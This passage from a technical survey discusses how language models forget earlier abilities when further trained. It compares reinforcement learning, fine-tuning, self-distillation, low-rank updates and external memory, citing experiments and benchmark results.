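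In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly the same scores on older abilities as they improved on the new task, while fine-tuned models forgot substantially, most of all in mathematics. The reinforcement learning included no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so such a penalty can't explain why it caused less forgetting.

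Their explanation is that most tasks have many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, with starting model π₀ and trained model π, it is

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

where the sum runs over possible answers y. The measure then averages this over inputs from the new task. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C.

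| Model | A | B | C | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After demonstrations that always answer B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |
| After rewards for any right answer | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time. The demonstrations taught the model to avoid A, although nothing was wrong with A. The rewards only moved probability away from C and left the balance between A and B almost unchanged.

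Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight changes explained 34%. Weighting those changes by Fisher information, as EWC does, raised this to only 58%, even though the calculation used inputs from the old task. In language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

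Two further tests suggest that the answers a model is trained on affect forgetting more than the algorithm does. On the digits, the researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network least, and ordinary training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, they separated two features of reinforcement learning, training on the model's own answers and making wrong answers less likely. Methods that trained on the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they also made wrong answers less likely.

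They also proved that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), which explained 93% of the variation in the digit experiment.

### Predicting forgetting without old data

The divergence is useful here because a user can calculate it from a copy of the downloaded model and inputs from the new task. A hospital could train several versions, discard those that learn the new reports poorly, and choose the remaining version with the smallest divergence. This would help with the problem, described earlier, of choosing settings without old validation data. It would not show how much the chosen version had forgotten, because relating the divergence to a loss in accuracy requires some old tests.

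But damage to old tasks doesn't always show in outputs on new inputs, as in the two-weight model. The weights (0, 1) and (0, 2) give the same output on task B, and therefore the same divergence, but only (0, 2) solves task A. The strong correlation in the experiments must therefore depend on how behaviour on new inputs relates to behaviour on old ones in the models and tasks tested.

Luo and colleagues make this objection precise. If D is the average divergence per token on the old task's inputs, then

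loss of old-task reward ≤ B√(HD/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum answer length in tokens. Divergence on new inputs can replace D only if the old and new inputs are similar enough. The bound is also loose. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires D to be no more than 0.00002.

### Reinforcement learning also forgets

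Luo and colleagues also question the tests that produced the optimistic results. One earlier study used datasets released two to seven years before its model, so the model may have seen similar material in pretraining, which could make the skills easier to retain. Luo and colleagues instead chose five datasets from 2025 that were less familiar to their models and trained the models on one dataset after another. GRPO and GSPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms that compare several answers to the same question.

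| Training method | Accuracy just after each task | Accuracy at the end | General tests (59.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on given answers | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GRPO with a divergence penalty on new inputs | 58.7% | 52.2% | – |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Without a divergence penalty, reinforcement learning lowered scores on these tasks by 11 to 14 points, compared with 22 points for fine-tuning. Both studies therefore found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, but they disagree on whether the remaining forgetting is small. The penalty reduced forgetting in this model, but not consistently across the three model sizes the researchers tested, and it made new tasks harder to learn.

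Continual Policy Optimization needs no old data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most, then penalises later changes to them. It resembles elastic weight consolidation (EWC) but takes less compute, because it uses movement in place of Fisher information. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a lower final accuracy, 56.2%, so movement does identify important weights. The method doesn't protect any weights during the first task, because it hasn't marked any yet. Its average on the general tests is high, but accuracy on questions about everyday photographs fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

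A model can forget even while it practises one fixed set of questions. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that reinforcement learning changes its own training data. In algorithms such as GRPO, a question that the model always answers correctly produces no gradient, so nothing maintains its ability to answer that question until it begins to fail again.

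To isolate this effect, the researchers saved the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and fine-tuned new copies of the starting model on them, one in the original order and another in random order. For a Llama model learning to program, the success rate on each question ended an average of 12.4 points below its best level with the original order and 4.3 points below with the random order. Replaying earlier successes reduced this drop in all six combinations of model and subject, and it also reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning itself. Users can replay answers without the developer's data because the model writes them during the users' own training run. However, these answers cover only the questions in that run.

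### A model that acts as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many users have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training. Their method relies on a language model's ability to imitate an example in its input without any change to its weights. For each question, it works as follows:

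1. The model, acting as the student, answers the question without help.
2. A second copy, the teacher, receives the question and an expert's answer to it.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's.

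The student learns from the expert without having to copy the expert's wording. In the tool-use task, the starting model solved 42% of the problems, while the teacher, which was shown an expert answer, solved all of them. The teacher diverged less from the starting model (0.68) than a model fine-tuned on the expert answers did (1.26).

The researchers then taught a model with 7 billion weights chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, its earlier skills declined quickly once the task changed. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also depends on a capable starting model. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points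 better with 14 billion. The researchers say some loss of earlier abilities remains.

Self-distillation can also damage the ability it is supposed to improve. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) took five models that reason at length before answering and trained them on mathematics problems whose full solutions only the teacher could see. All five got worse at competition mathematics. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the least affected model's score fell from 61.2% to 60.4%.

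Because the teacher was given the solution, its probabilities discouraged the student from writing words such as "wait" or "maybe" when it reconsidered its approach. The trained models checked their work less and wrote shorter answers, which improved results when the researchers limited answers to 4,000–8,000 tokens but worsened them when they allowed over 30,000. On-policy training from a larger teacher that was not given the solution raised the smallest model's score to 39.2%, so giving the teacher the solution caused the damage.

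Shenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite on medical questions, where self-distillation raised a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%. Their training examples gave answers without reasoning. This may explain part of the difference, since Kaur and colleagues found much milder damage when the teacher was given only the final answer. The studies also differed in subject and length of reasoning.

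### Smaller updates

Many users adapt large models with the low-rank updates described earlier. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an update of rank 16 has 131,072 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. If the user keeps the update separate from the downloaded weights, removing it restores the original model exactly. But the system must determine when to remove it, which is the task-identity problem again.

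The update can still cause forgetting while it is active, as it did in the image models trained without protection. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finds that preventing forgetting in robot models requires low-rank updates and a large pretrained model as well as on-policy reinforcement learning. However, low rank can't explain the advantage of reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor*, because all the methods there made full-rank changes to the weights.

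### Is interference now the lesser problem?

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that the field focused on small models for too long. In wider networks, gradients from different tasks are sparser and closer to perpendicular, so training on one task disturbs the others less. Pretraining reduces forgetting further, especially in larger models. Lampinen partly attributes the success of large language models to this reduced interference, which lets them retain a rare pattern until the next example of it appears. Lampinen considers interference a remaining problem, but a smaller one than current models' weakness at cumulative learning.

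Results from on-policy training and Continual Policy Optimization show that large pretrained models can learn several tasks with little forgetting, even without the original data. But ordinary fine-tuning causes severe forgetting in models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and in the 2023 tests larger models forgot more. Those models had at most 7 billion weights, so the trend may reverse at larger sizes. The comparison also depends on what each model could do at the start, since a stronger model has more ability to lose.

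Developers can also repair lost abilities in ways that users who have only the weights cannot. For those users, interference is therefore a lesser problem only if they use a suitable training method. The claim about cumulative learning has better support, much of it from systems that try to learn without changing the weights.

### Keeping the memory outside the model

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system can balance stability and plasticity without continually updating its weights, by storing records, instructions or documents and adding the relevant ones to the model's input. Because the weights do not change, the model keeps what it learned in pretraining, so lack of access to the pretraining data matters much less.

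Supplying new facts in a model's input can work very well. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a model on natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. With the right article in its input, the model answered 91% of questions correctly in every detail, compared with 89% after self-distillation into its weights and 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment always supplied the right article, which a real search can't guarantee.

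If a language model has a memory outside its weights, it can consult its earlier work while doing new work, so the assumption that past data are unavailable no longer applies to anything after release. A patient's record that is not allowed to leave the hospital still cannot be stored in such a memory elsewhere. Deleting data from the memory is simpler than removing it from the weights because an operator can remove an entry, but the operator must also delete any notes derived from it.

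Current systems are often poor at using this access. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested models from early 2026 on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one field, a model answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose layout changed halfway through. They compared each system with a version that started every problem afresh, and divided the system's gain over that version by the largest gain possible.

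The best result, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes. ACE, a dedicated memory system, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Early mistaken conclusions often persisted despite feedback that the models' answers were wrong. Keeping the whole history amounts to storing all the past data, however, and a model's input has a maximum length.

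Notes can also interfere with each other. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired programs of several recurring kinds and stored useful instructions. Letting it retrieve only instructions from the same kind of task raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, with everything else held fixed. Across 27 randomly ordered sequences, an agent with one shared memory did slightly worse than an agent that never updated its memory. *AgentCL* likewise finds that memory can make agents worse when earlier tasks contain little that later ones can reuse. Differences between memory designs became much clearer on sequences built with reusable parts.

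*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between notes and weights. In each puzzle, the learner must work out a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The learner faced 200 puzzles built from 25 rules, and each rule reappeared seven times with new grids. Each wrong answer and each demonstration the learner requested added to its penalty. Afterwards, the researchers froze the learner and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar rules. The table shows how much lower the penalty was for Qwen3.5-9B than for the same system with nothing carried over.

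| What the learner carried forward | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Every demonstration it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| A low-rank weight update | 57% | 29% |

The agents failed on familiar rules partly because of their design. One agent with a stronger model wrote down a rule for every task, but its software selected six notes before the next task was known. The selected notes included the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns. When explicitly instructed to write, test and store a program for each rule, the stronger model saved 74% on familiar rules and 7% on new ones, though the 7% could be due to chance.

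Only the weight update clearly helped with new rules, as Lampinen's emphasis on cumulative learning would suggest. But the update trained the model to imitate a stronger one that had expert instructions, and part of the gain came from learning to operate the agent software. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, without success. All the tests were grid puzzles, so the results don't show whether the update damaged the model's other abilities.

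Lampinen suggests combining the approaches by having the system use notes and retrieved documents immediately and distill them into its weights later. Changing the weights would make forgetting possible again. The system could replay records of its own work, but it would not have the data used to train the original model.
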